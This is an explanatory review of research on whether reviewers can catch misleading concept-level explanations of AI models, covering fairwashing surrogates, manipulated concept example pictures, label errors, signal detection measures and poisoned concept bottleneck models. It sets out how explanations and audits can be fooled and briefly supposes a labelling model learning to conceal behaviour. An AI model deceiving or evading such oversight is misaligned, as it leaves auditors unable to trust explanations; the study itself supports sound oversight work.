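# Can human reviewers detect misleading concept-level explanations of AI models?

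## What are concept-level explanations, and when is one misleading?

A concept-level explanation describes how an AI model reached a decision, or how it works internally, using named concepts that people understand. For an image classifier, the concept may be "stripes"; for a language model, a system that reads and writes text, it may be "criticism of regulation". Most modern AI models are neural networks, which learn from examples, and nobody writes down the rules they end up following. Developers, auditors and regulators who want to know why a model behaves as it does therefore often depend on an explanation produced by a separate procedure. If that explanation is wrong about something that matters to their decision, a reviewer may approve a model they would have rejected had they known how it works.

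Experiments so far provide mostly indirect evidence on whether reviewers would notice a misleading explanation. No known study has given people deliberately falsified concept labels for a model with a planted behaviour, which is a behaviour that researchers train into a model on purpose so that they know the correct finding. Researchers have instead studied honest explanations of flawed models, doctored explanations of simple models, and labels that were unintentionally wrong.

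### How activations get their names

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic presents a tool for reading the activations of its Claude models, describes the process as turning words into long lists of numbers and then back into words. The numbers have no names, and training, which adjusts the network until its outputs are good, does not require any single number to stand for something a person would recognise.

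A list of activations can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Inputs that have something in common often lie towards the same side of that space, so a direction in it can correspond to a concept. The direction has no name by itself, and the four common forms of concept-level explanation get the name from different sources.

An analyst can start from a concept, which she names and defines with example pictures, and look for its direction in a network's activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) did this with concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether "stripes" matter when a network recognises zebras, the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that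 best separates the two sets, and the concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary. If moving the activations slightly in that direction tends to raise the network's score for "zebra", the explanation is that stripes count in favour of "zebra".

Developers can also choose the named concepts before training a model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced a design that predicts these concepts from the input and then computes its decision from those predictions alone. A model that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray might first output values for "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space", then a severity grade. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can overwrite that value and see the grade change. On the knee data, correcting two concepts cut the typical error of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The grade depends on the value labeled "bone spurs",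 but it remains an open question whether that value carries only information about bone spurs.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). To name a feature, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and writes down what they share. For one feature, nearly all of those texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

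The newest form is the activation verbalizer, a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. Anthropic's example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model has written any of the second, the verbalizer's text already mentions "rabbit" as a rhyme. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes and is trained to produce text from which another copy can reconstruct the original activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this method with sparse autoencoders, whose features are labeled afterward by inspection, because the verbalizer's English description takes the place of the code itself. A reviewer who doubts the label "Golden Gate Bridge" on a sparse autoencoder's feature can compare it with the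 texts on which that feature is active, but a verbalizer's sentence has no corresponding feature to check.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

People praise explanations for three different qualities and often use the words interchangeably.

Fidelity measures how often a surrogate model gives the same output as the model it explains. A surrogate is an explanation that is itself a small working model, such as a short list of if-then rules built to imitate a complex model. If it gives the same answer as the original for 98 of 100 loan applicants, its fidelity is 98%, whichever rules it uses.

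Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually relies on. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept measuring plausibility and calling it faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system than without it, because the type of highlight would show them whether the answer was correct. Yet none of the highlights would describe the model's reasoning. Better decisions by users therefore do not show that an explanation is faithful.

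Jacovi and Goldberg went further and argued that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This argument is hard to answer when a reviewer has only the explanation. It is weaker when the reviewer can also test the model on chosen inputs or look at the examples behind a label, because the reviewer can then compare the explanation with other evidence. The argument also does not rule out experiments with planted behaviour, in which the researchers know what the model relies on but the participants do not.

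Their worst case was a plausible but unfaithful explanation, such as one that a judge reads alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. But they also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation departs from the model somewhere because it simplifies, so a definition of "misleading" that included any departure would apply to every explanation.

### Misleading means a wrong verdict

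Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, offered a definition that avoids this difficulty by looking at the decision the explanation leads to. Call the model B and the explanation E. Let O(E) be 1 if the user trusts B after seeing E, and 0 if not. Let O∗(B) be 1 if B really is trustworthy, and 0 if not. The explanation misleads when

O(E) ≠ O∗(B).

Under this definition, errors in an explanation do not make it misleading unless they affect the reviewer's verdict. An accurate explanation can still mislead by omitting something that matters to the verdict. The definition also covers a clumsy explanation that makes a sound model look biased and leads the reviewer to reject the model. Because O(E) depends on the user, the same explanation may mislead a hurried reviewer but not a careful one.

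O∗(B) is difficult to establish because someone has to determine the correct verdict. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a "black box" that was secretly a readable set of rules, showed the rules to some of their participants, and treated those participants' verdict as correct. More generally, an explanation is misleading if it leads a reviewer to a verdict they would reverse if they knew how the model worked. No one can yet lay out the workings of a large neural network in this way, which is why planted behaviours are so important to the research.

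### Where the fault lies and where it comes from

Take an invented recruitment model that marks down applicants who attended a women's college. A reviewer might fail to learn this for several reasons.

The fault may lie only in the model. In that case, the explanation accurately lists "women's college", but as the thirtieth of forty concepts, and the reviewer overlooks it. The explanation method may instead be at fault, either because it produces a surrogate that reaches nearly the same decisions using different features or because it tests for a concept with badly chosen examples. Kim and colleagues pointed out that even a random set of pictures yields a concept activation vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded any concept whose scores were inconsistent. Or the label may be wrong. For example, the method may correctly isolate a feature that responds to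 women's colleges, and every number in the report may be right, but the feature is labeled "private education".

Reviewers need different checks for these faults. Closer reading can catch the overlooked concept but not the surrogate, because the surrogate is complete and coherent in itself. Reviewers can detect the false label only by checking the texts that activate the feature. The fault in the model also has a harder variant, in which someone has trained the model so that a sound method makes it look harmless.

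Any of these faults may be an honest error. Templeton and colleagues reported that the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a mild example, also activates weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, noted that by the researchers' own scoring, the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. The name fits the strongest examples but not most of the others. Errors also arise by chance, because among thousands of features some will line up with any concept one looks for. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) examined the 512 most active features in one layer of a small language model and found that 129 passed a statistical test for carrying information about whether a film review was positive or negative. The paper treats the rest as noise. That goes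 too far, since a feature unrelated to sentiment may still mean something, but the result is a reason for caution about picking out "sentiment features" by eye.

Misleading explanations can also come from a dishonest developer, who can choose among many explanations that fit the model about equally well or give a feature a more favorable name. Using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing.

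Finally, a model can write the labels. This became practical with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored a description for each of the 307,200 neurons, or single computing units, in the older model GPT-2. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions and found high error rates even among those in which GPT-4 was most confident. These errors appear unintentional, but a future labelling model might learn to conceal something. This concern is greatest with verbalizers, because each begins as a copy of the model it describes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful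 explanations.

Honest labelling errors can affect almost any feature, including many that no reviewer cares about, but a dishonest labeller would mislabel the features the reviewer is going to examine. An error rate measured on honest labels therefore gives no upper bound on the harm a dishonest labeller could do.

### Why trust is the wrong thing to measure

Many studies of explanations ask people how much they trust the model. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's version, each of 41 law students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said yes or no when asked if they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Comparing the groups shows whether an explanation changes verdicts, but not whether anyone would have picked out the bad explanation from among good ones. A student who says no may have spotted a fault, or may dislike the idea of algorithms in court.

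People can trust one kind of explanation more even when another kind helps them catch errors better. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, wrong about a quarter of the time, gave a recommendation with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People caught the AI's errors better with the similar meals, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. An ingredient list is in effect a small concept-level explanation, so the result is worrying, although the errors were in the AI's advice and the researchers had not falsified the lists to hide anything.

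*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found the same pattern with written chains of reasoning that contained planted mistakes. The more people agreed with and trusted the model, the less often they detected the error. Omissions were the worst case. Participants both missed the error and reported high agreement or trust in 27.5% of trials with an omission, compared with 14.5% of trials with a contradiction. Questionnaires have a further weakness with concept bottleneck models. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports that its trust questions did not separate trust in the concepts from trust in the final prediction, and a reviewer shown a false label needs to doubt the concepts specifically.

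### Hits and false alarms

A better measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Applying it to explanations requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of misleading explanations that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-misleading explanations that the reviewer flags.

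On a strict reading of the definition O(E) ≠ O∗(B), a reviewer who sees through an explanation has not been misled by it, so there could be no hits. The experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand which explanations count as misleading, based on the verdict a reader would reach by taking them at face value.

Both rates are necessary because a reviewer can score 100% on hits by flagging everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a test scoring only hits "rewards suspicion". In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models, rather than human reviewers, check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Together the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations. But the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the good ones, and 96% when they came with a detailed account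 of the checking supposedly done.

An invented example shows how the two rates work together. Of 100 explanations, 10 are misleading. The reviewer flags 6 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Honest | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Only 6 of the 24 flags are correct, or 25%. Of the 76 explanations that pass, 4 are misleading, or about 5%, which is roughly half the original 10%. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this reduction, because the reviewer is right in 78 cases out of 100, while someone who passed every explanation would be right in 90.

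Signal detection theory also separates a reviewer's skill from their tendency to flag explanations. Skill, or sensitivity, is d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. This reviewer's d′ is about 1.1, compared with zero for someone who flags at random. The tendency to flag is measured by c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)], which is about 0.3 here. A positive value means the reviewer leans towards passing explanations. Warning reviewers may lower c without changing d′, in which case they catch more misleading explanations only by also rejecting more honest ones.

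Careful reviewers can still have a low hit rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether the relevant cues are accessible to the overseer and whether the overseer notices them. If a false label is perfectly plausible and the reviewer sees nothing else, there is no cue to notice.

The value of a flag also depends on how common misleading explanations are. If the same reviewer, with the same two rates, checks 1,000 explanations of which 10 mislead, only 6 of the 204 flags will be correct, or about 3%. Sparse autoencoders produce millions of features, so an auditor reading their labels to find one hidden behaviour may well face worse odds.

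## How can an explanation match a model's decisions and hide its reasons?

A reviewer who doubts a surrogate model can check its fidelity score. With personal data, even a high score doesn't make it safe to assume that the original model works roughly as the surrogate's rules describe, because one fact about a person often predicts another.

The proofs and measurements on this problem examine whether misleading explanations with high fidelity exist and how easy they are to find, and therefore whether a high fidelity score is a good reason to trust an explanation. They don't involve human reviewers. Most of the surrogates use ordinary inputs, such as age or prior arrests, rather than labels on a network's internals.

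### A perfect match with the wrong reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that even perfect fidelity is not enough. They write L(E, B) for the share of cases in which explanation E and model B give different answers, so fidelity is 1 − L(E, B). Their proof is an example with two inputs. Reviewers expect the model to use x₁, and they forbid it to use x₂. In the data, the two inputs always have the same value, which varies from person to person along a bell curve centred on zero. The model looks only at the forbidden input:

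B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The explanation mentions only the permitted one:

E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

E and B both give 1 for a person with x₁ = x₂ = 0.7 and 0 for a person with x₁ = x₂ = −0.4. Because the inputs are equal for everyone, E and B agree on every case, so L(E, B) = 0 and fidelity is 100%. Collecting more data would not reveal a difference, because x₁ equals x₂ for each new person too. The two rules can disagree only when x₁ and x₂ differ. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, for example, the explanation gives 1 and the model gives 0. No such person exists in the data, but a reviewer who can run the model on invented inputs could test this case.

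Perfect correlation is rare, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also gave a more general condition. A misleading explanation with high fidelity exists when the permitted inputs contain enough information to reconstruct the forbidden one and a readable model can use that information. Permitted inputs that carry it are called proxy features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples of apparently neutral features that can carry the same information as a protected attribute.

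The condition in symbols needs a few more models. Let E now be the best readable explanation of B, free to use any input. Let B₊ be the complex model that comes closest to B without using forbidden inputs, and let E₊ be the best readable explanation of B₊ that also avoids them. Two quantities then matter:

- r = L(B₊, B) is the disagreement that comes from giving up the forbidden inputs. It is small when the permitted inputs can stand in for them.
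- a is the extra disagreement with B₊ that comes from keeping forbidden inputs out of its explanation. It should be close to zero, since B₊ does not use those inputs anyway.

The result is

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2r + a.

If the unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model in 2% of cases, and r and a are 1% each, the explanation that omits the forbidden input disagrees in at most 5% of cases, so its fidelity is at least 95%. The bound counts r twice because the proof replaces B with B₊ and later switches back, and each switch can add an error of r.

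Such an explanation is only "potentially misleading" under the theorem, because the theorem assumes that people judge a model by the inputs they see and by the fidelity score. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested that assumption in their bail study. The fidelity score barely differed between two of the surrogates they built for it. One disclosed the model's use of race and gender and scored 98.9%. The other left both out, mentioned earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead, and scored 98.2%.

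An explanation with high fidelity can also make a model look worse than it is. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that this may have happened to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple surrogate model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the scores of a tool that never receives race as an input. Rudin argues that the surrogate could not settle what COMPAS uses, not that COMPAS is fair. She prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

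### Fairwashing and its cost in fidelity

The explanation in the two-input example hides the model's reasons but not its decisions. If a model approves fewer women than men, a surrogate with perfect fidelity does the same, and anyone who counts the approvals will find the gap. To make the outcomes look fairer too, the surrogate has to disagree with the model in some cases.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, described the typical case: a company fears an audit, or faces complaints from a group of customers, and presents a readable surrogate that is fairer than the model it really uses. They measured fidelity on the people in that group, and unfairness as

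|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|,

where ŷ = 1 is a favourable decision and s records which of two social groups a person belongs to. This is simply the difference between the two approval rates.

An invented example shows how little fidelity a company may have to give up. A lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. It approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so its unfairness is 0.30. A surrogate copies every decision about group A but approves 60% of group B.

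| | Applicants | Model approves | Surrogate approves | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| Group B | 200 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 600 | 60 |

The surrogate's unfairness is zero and its fidelity is 94%. Fidelity falls by the gap multiplied by the share of applicants in the group whose decisions are changed, here 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Lowering group A's approval rate to 30% would also have closed the gap, but it would have required 240 changes and reduced fidelity to 76%.

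Under this formula, the smaller a group is, the less its treatment affects the fidelity score. If group B made up 5% of the applicants, a surrogate could erase the same gap and still have a fidelity of 98.5%.

The overall score also averages very different results across groups. In the example, the surrogate agrees with the model on all of group A but only 70% of group B. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that large differences of this kind can be a sign of fairwashing, although any imperfect surrogate will show some difference between groups.

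The example assumes that the surrogate copies everything else perfectly, which real rule lists do not. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues tested theirs on US census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and on records of offenders in Florida, to predict who will reoffend. Both black boxes were random forests, which combine many decision trees. From the rule lists with at most half the model's unfairness, they selected the one with the highest fidelity. On the census data, the selected list had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with the model's 0.13, and a fidelity of 90.8%. On the Florida data, its unfairness was 0.080, compared with the model's 0.17, but its fidelity was only 74.8%. The Florida result poses little threat, because a surrogate that disagrees with the model on a quarter of the cases ought to worry any reviewer who checks its fidelity.

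Single decisions were easier to fairwash, because an explanation of one person's result has full fidelity if it gives that person the same result. The researchers looked at 2,634 women in the census data who had received the unfavourable prediction and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap between women and men. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same prediction and showed no gap among those matches. Someone who receives only the explanation of her own unfavourable prediction has no other decisions to compare it with.

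### How large is the risk?

The 2019 results did not show whether the census data were an unusually easy case, or whether a surrogate fitted to one group of people would fail on others. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues examined both questions in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021). They trained four types of black box, including a deep neural network and a random forest, on each of four datasets. They then explained these black boxes with three types of surrogate: rule lists, decision trees, and logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs. They used four definitions of fairness. The table gives the fidelity of logistic regressions that were at most half as unfair as the black box they explained.

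| Dataset | Prediction | Groups compared | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (48,842 people, US) | Earns over $50,000 | Women and men | Above 92% |
| Bank Marketing (41,175 customers, Portugal) | Opens a term deposit | Aged 30–60 and all others | Above 96% |
| COMPAS (6,150 offenders, Florida) | Reoffends within two years | Black and white people | Above 81% |
| Default Credit (29,986 cardholders, Taiwan) | Fails to pay | Women and men | Above 90% |

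These figures are minimums across the fairness definitions and black boxes. The low figure for COMPAS comes from a single definition, equalized odds, which compares two error rates at once. Under the other three definitions, fidelity on COMPAS was about 93%, almost the same as a logistic regression achieved with no fairness requirement. Halving the apparent unfairness therefore barely reduced fidelity, probably because a simple surrogate gets some cases wrong anyway and the fairness requirement mainly changes which ones. The Default Credit result is weaker evidence because the black boxes there had an unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04, so there was little to hide.

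The researchers also tested the surrogates on a separate group of people whose data they had not used to build them. Fidelity and unfairness were close to those in the audited group. An auditor who secretly assembled a second group of applicants would catch a few surrogates whose fidelity dropped sharply, but would miss most of them.

Many surrogates also carried over to other models. One that matched a neural network on 95% of the census cases matched the other three black boxes on 93% to 95%. The four models agreed with one another on about 95% of cases, which makes this result less surprising. Some other combinations failed to carry over. Still, a company that updates its model could often keep its old explanation without a noticeable loss of fidelity.

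Aïvodji and colleagues concluded that fidelity alone is a poor guide and proposed measuring the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. A fidelity score of 95% is informative if every surrogate that reaches it is about as unfair as the model, because nobody can then produce a fair-looking one. The score means very little if the range extends down to zero, because a surrogate can then reach 95% fidelity and show no unfairness. The range was wider for the census data than for COMPAS.

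These results matter most to a reviewer who judges the model by its surrogate. A reviewer who has the model's actual decisions and each applicant's group can calculate the gap directly, without using the surrogate's approval rates.

### Would a readable model avoid the problem?

Rudin advises people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use models they can read directly. A readable model is its own explanation, so there is no second model whose reasons could differ. She also argues that "Explanations must be wrong" and cannot have perfect fidelity, since a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. The two-input example is an exception to the claim about fidelity, because its explanation matches the model's decision in every case that occurs. But the explanation still gives the wrong reason, which supports her larger point.

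Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate, where the inputs are already meaningful. Her main evidence is COMPAS, a tool that uses more than 130 factors. A list of three rules learned from data predicts rearrest about equally well in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A reviewer who thinks bail decisions should not depend on sex can see that the first rule uses it.

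Other problems are not visible in the rules. Age and prior offences correlate with race in these data, so a rule list that never mentions race may still treat Black and white defendants very differently. The reviewer knows which inputs the model uses but has to find out which are proxy features. She also has to know that the model she read is the one in use. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) analyses the case in which a company passes an audit with one model and then deploys another, which agrees with the first only on the cases the auditor checked.

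Images and text are harder to explain, because a single pixel means nothing to a reader and there is little to write rules about. Concept bottleneck models are meant to supply meaningful inputs, but they suffer from leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) explains that training can push extra information into the values of the named concepts because this improves the final prediction. Its example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the value labeled "tumour grade". If a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation may then change for reasons unrelated to the grade. In that case the decision does pass through the named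 concept, but the name is misleading because the value also contains information about spread.

Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by training the two halves of the model separately and passing on only a yes or no for each concept, but this may greatly reduce accuracy. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) compared bird classifiers that had only 22 named concepts. A classifier without leakage identified the species in 48% of cases. One with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73%, recognised the named concepts about as well, and gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts. He concludes that some leakage is benign, and that when the list of concepts is incomplete, the concepts cannot fully explain a model's predictions even without leakage.

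This is a good argument for someone who needs an accurate classifier, but it should not satisfy a reviewer looking for a concealed reason. Most of the 26-point improvement presumably comes from information that the named concepts don't cover, and a reviewer can't identify that information from the similar weights on those concepts.

Language models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built Steerling-8B around a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so an interpretable model no longer has to be a very weak one. The score for each output splits exactly into contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. The parts add up to the score even if a concept's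 name is wrong, and the names come largely from an automated system that labeled the training text.

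## How far can the labels on a model's internals be trusted?

Even when a model is built around named concepts, reviewers must decide whether to believe the names. For most models, the names come from outside the model, either from an analyst's example pictures or from a language model's description of a feature. Research on these methods tests whether the names are accurate and how easily someone could distort them. Only the study of a system called DECODE showed people the labels, and none of those labels had been deliberately falsified.

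### Scoring a concept

To measure how much a concept matters, Kim and colleagues cut the network in two at the layer where they found the concept activation vector. The first part, f, turns a picture x into activations f(x). The second part, h, turns those activations into a score for a class such as "zebra". The model's sensitivity to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length one. The gradient ∇h(f(x)) lists how fast the zebra score rises as each activation increases, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score for that picture if S(x) is positive and lowers it if S(x) is negative.

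The analyst repeats this for every zebra picture and reports the share with a positive result, known as the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"):

TCAV = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) ÷ (all zebra pictures).

A score of 0.9 means that stripes count in favour of "zebra" in 90% of the pictures, even if only slightly. A meaningless direction should score about 0.5, so the scores from the repeated training runs have to differ reliably from 0.5.

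Suppose a layer has just two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). For one zebra picture the gradient is (2, −1), so S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. For another it is (1, −2), so S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0. One of the two S values is positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5.

### The comparison pictures count too

Someone checking this result would naturally look at the striped pictures. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that the comparison pictures matter just as much. They treated the vector as a random quantity, because each new draw of pictures gives a slightly different one. For one common way of computing it, the average vector before scaling is

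μ(concept) − μ(comparison),

where each μ is the mean activation for pictures of that kind. The spread around this average shrinks as the analyst adds pictures, but the average itself stays where it was. Ten thousand badly chosen comparison pictures therefore give a very stable vector that still reflects the bad choice.

In the two-activation example, suppose the striped pictures average (3, 4) and the comparison pictures average (0, 0). Scaling the difference to length one gives the vector (0.6, 0.8) used above. A second analyst keeps the striped pictures but uses comparison pictures that average (0, 5). The difference is now (3, −1), which scales to (0.95, −0.32). The sensitivities for the same two zebra pictures become 2.2 and 1.6, so the TCAV score rises from 0.5 to 1, although the model has not changed.

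There is no correct set of comparison pictures, and Schnoor and colleagues call the choice "rather arbitrary". Repeating the test with new pictures can show that the vector changes each time, but it can't reveal a bias that all the comparison pictures share, for instance because they come from the same collection. Changing the formula may not help either. With equal numbers of concept and comparison pictures, a second method gives exactly the same direction, and a third comes close to it under some settings.

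To test a worst case, Schnoor and colleagues adjusted the vector for an image classifier to push the sensitivities of three classes towards whichever sign they chose. They worked directly on the activations, so the result shows how far the scores can move, but not whether ordinary-looking pictures would move them as far.

### Altered example pictures

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, did use pictures. They altered only the concept examples, by at most about 3% of each pixel's range, and left the model unchanged. Their score was the average size of S(x) rather than the share of positive values. At four layers of an image classifier, the score for zebras was between 0.66 and 0.90 with the original striped pictures and between 0.17 and 0.44 with the altered ones. Scales likewise lost importance for recognising snakes, although at one layer the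 score for green snakes barely changed. The same approach made corgis and dumbbells look important for recognising honeycombs.

A reviewer would have had little evidence that the explanation was misleading, because the changes to the pictures were subtle, the model's answers did not change, and the result held across 70 sets of comparison pictures. Brown and Kvinge did not test any reviewers, however. Most people would probably question a report that stripes don't matter for zebras, but they would have less reason to question a similar report about an unfamiliar texture in a medical scan.

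In one of their experiments, Brown and Kvinge used feature visualisation, which generates an image that part of a network responds to strongly. Some versions steer the image towards a concept. When they gave it the altered examples, the images for "striped" and "dotted" no longer resembled stripes or dots. A reviewer who asked for such images might notice that something was wrong without knowing what.

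Plain random noise also lowered the zebra score, from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer but only from 0.68 to 0.67 at another, so poor pictures can mislead a reviewer even when nobody intends it. As a precaution, reviewers can collect their own examples. This takes little effort, since Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with 30 pictures from a search engine, but the reviewer's choice of comparison pictures will still affect the result.

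### One vector for all layers

A developer who reports the score at a single layer can also choose the layer. In one image classifier, the score of "dotted" for zebras averaged 0.46 across layers with a standard deviation of 0.22, and at one layer every concept tested scored high. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) merges the vectors from all layers into one global vector and translates it back to each layer, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.02. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because the method trains the merging step to reduce differences between layers, and a steady score can still be wrong.

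Their test under tampering is more informative. They used Brown and Kvinge's technique at one layer to make "dotted" look important for zebras.

| Score of "dotted" for zebras | Before | After tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector, targeted layer | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Global vector, targeted layer | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary vectors, average of layers | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Global vector, average of layers | 0.37 | 0.53 |

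The global vector removed three quarters of the increase at the targeted layer but less than half of the average increase. The case study covered only one concept, and the tampering targeted a single layer rather than the global vector. An attacker who knew about the defence might do better against it.

### Unfaithful without any tampering

Concept-based explanations can also be badly wrong when everyone involved is honest. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, examined seven methods that find concepts in an image model automatically and give each one an importance. They asked whether a person could get from the explanation to the model's output by simple arithmetic: multiply the strength of each concept by its importance and add up the results for each class. They then compared the implied probabilities p̂ with the model's probabilities p:

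error = ½ Σ |p − p̂|, averaged over pictures.

The sum runs over all classes, and the maximum error is 1. If the model gives 70% to "cat" and 30% to "dog" but the explanation implies 50% each, the error is 0.2.

On a task with about a hundred kinds of object, the best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195, and the others ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. One method, ICE, had nearly perfect fidelity, picking the same top class as the model for 98.9% of pictures, but its error was 0.628 because its account of how the model weighed the alternatives was mostly wrong.

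Earlier measures had made these methods look better. Kumar and Ahuja tested those measures by taking a perfect explanation from the model's own final layer and replacing parts of it with random numbers. One measure still gave a perfect score after all the concept importances were randomised, because it never used them. Another gave 9% agreement with the model for the perfect explanation and 98% for a completely random one. A reviewer who relied on a published faithfulness score could therefore have accepted an explanation with meaningless importances.

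This measure of faithfulness is demanding. Most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so they do poorly on other pictures. That may not matter to a reviewer who only wants to know why a picture was classified as a zebra. The measure also covers only the final layer, where simple arithmetic can in principle reproduce the model exactly. Faithfulness should be easiest to achieve there, but none of the seven methods achieved it.

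### Planted associations in the concept layer

Concept bottleneck models avoid this gap because their decisions do depend on the concept values. But a model can name every concept correctly and still have learned a bad rule for combining them. If an attacker contaminates the training data, the model may give an answer the attacker chose whenever a certain combination of concepts appears, and behave normally otherwise. Checking the concept names would not expose this rule, because each name is still correct.

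*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence called ConceptGuard, which sorts concepts into groups with similar names, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. This makes a planted combination of concepts much less effective if it is spread over several groups. The table shows how often two kinds of planted association produced the intended answer.

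| Dataset | Without defence | With ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 45% and 90% | 12% and 17% |
| Animals (50 categories) | 48% and 64% | 14% and 9% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed about the same for birds and rose slightly for animals. The contamination had lowered accuracy by only two to four percentage points, a drop that a reviewer could easily attribute to chance.

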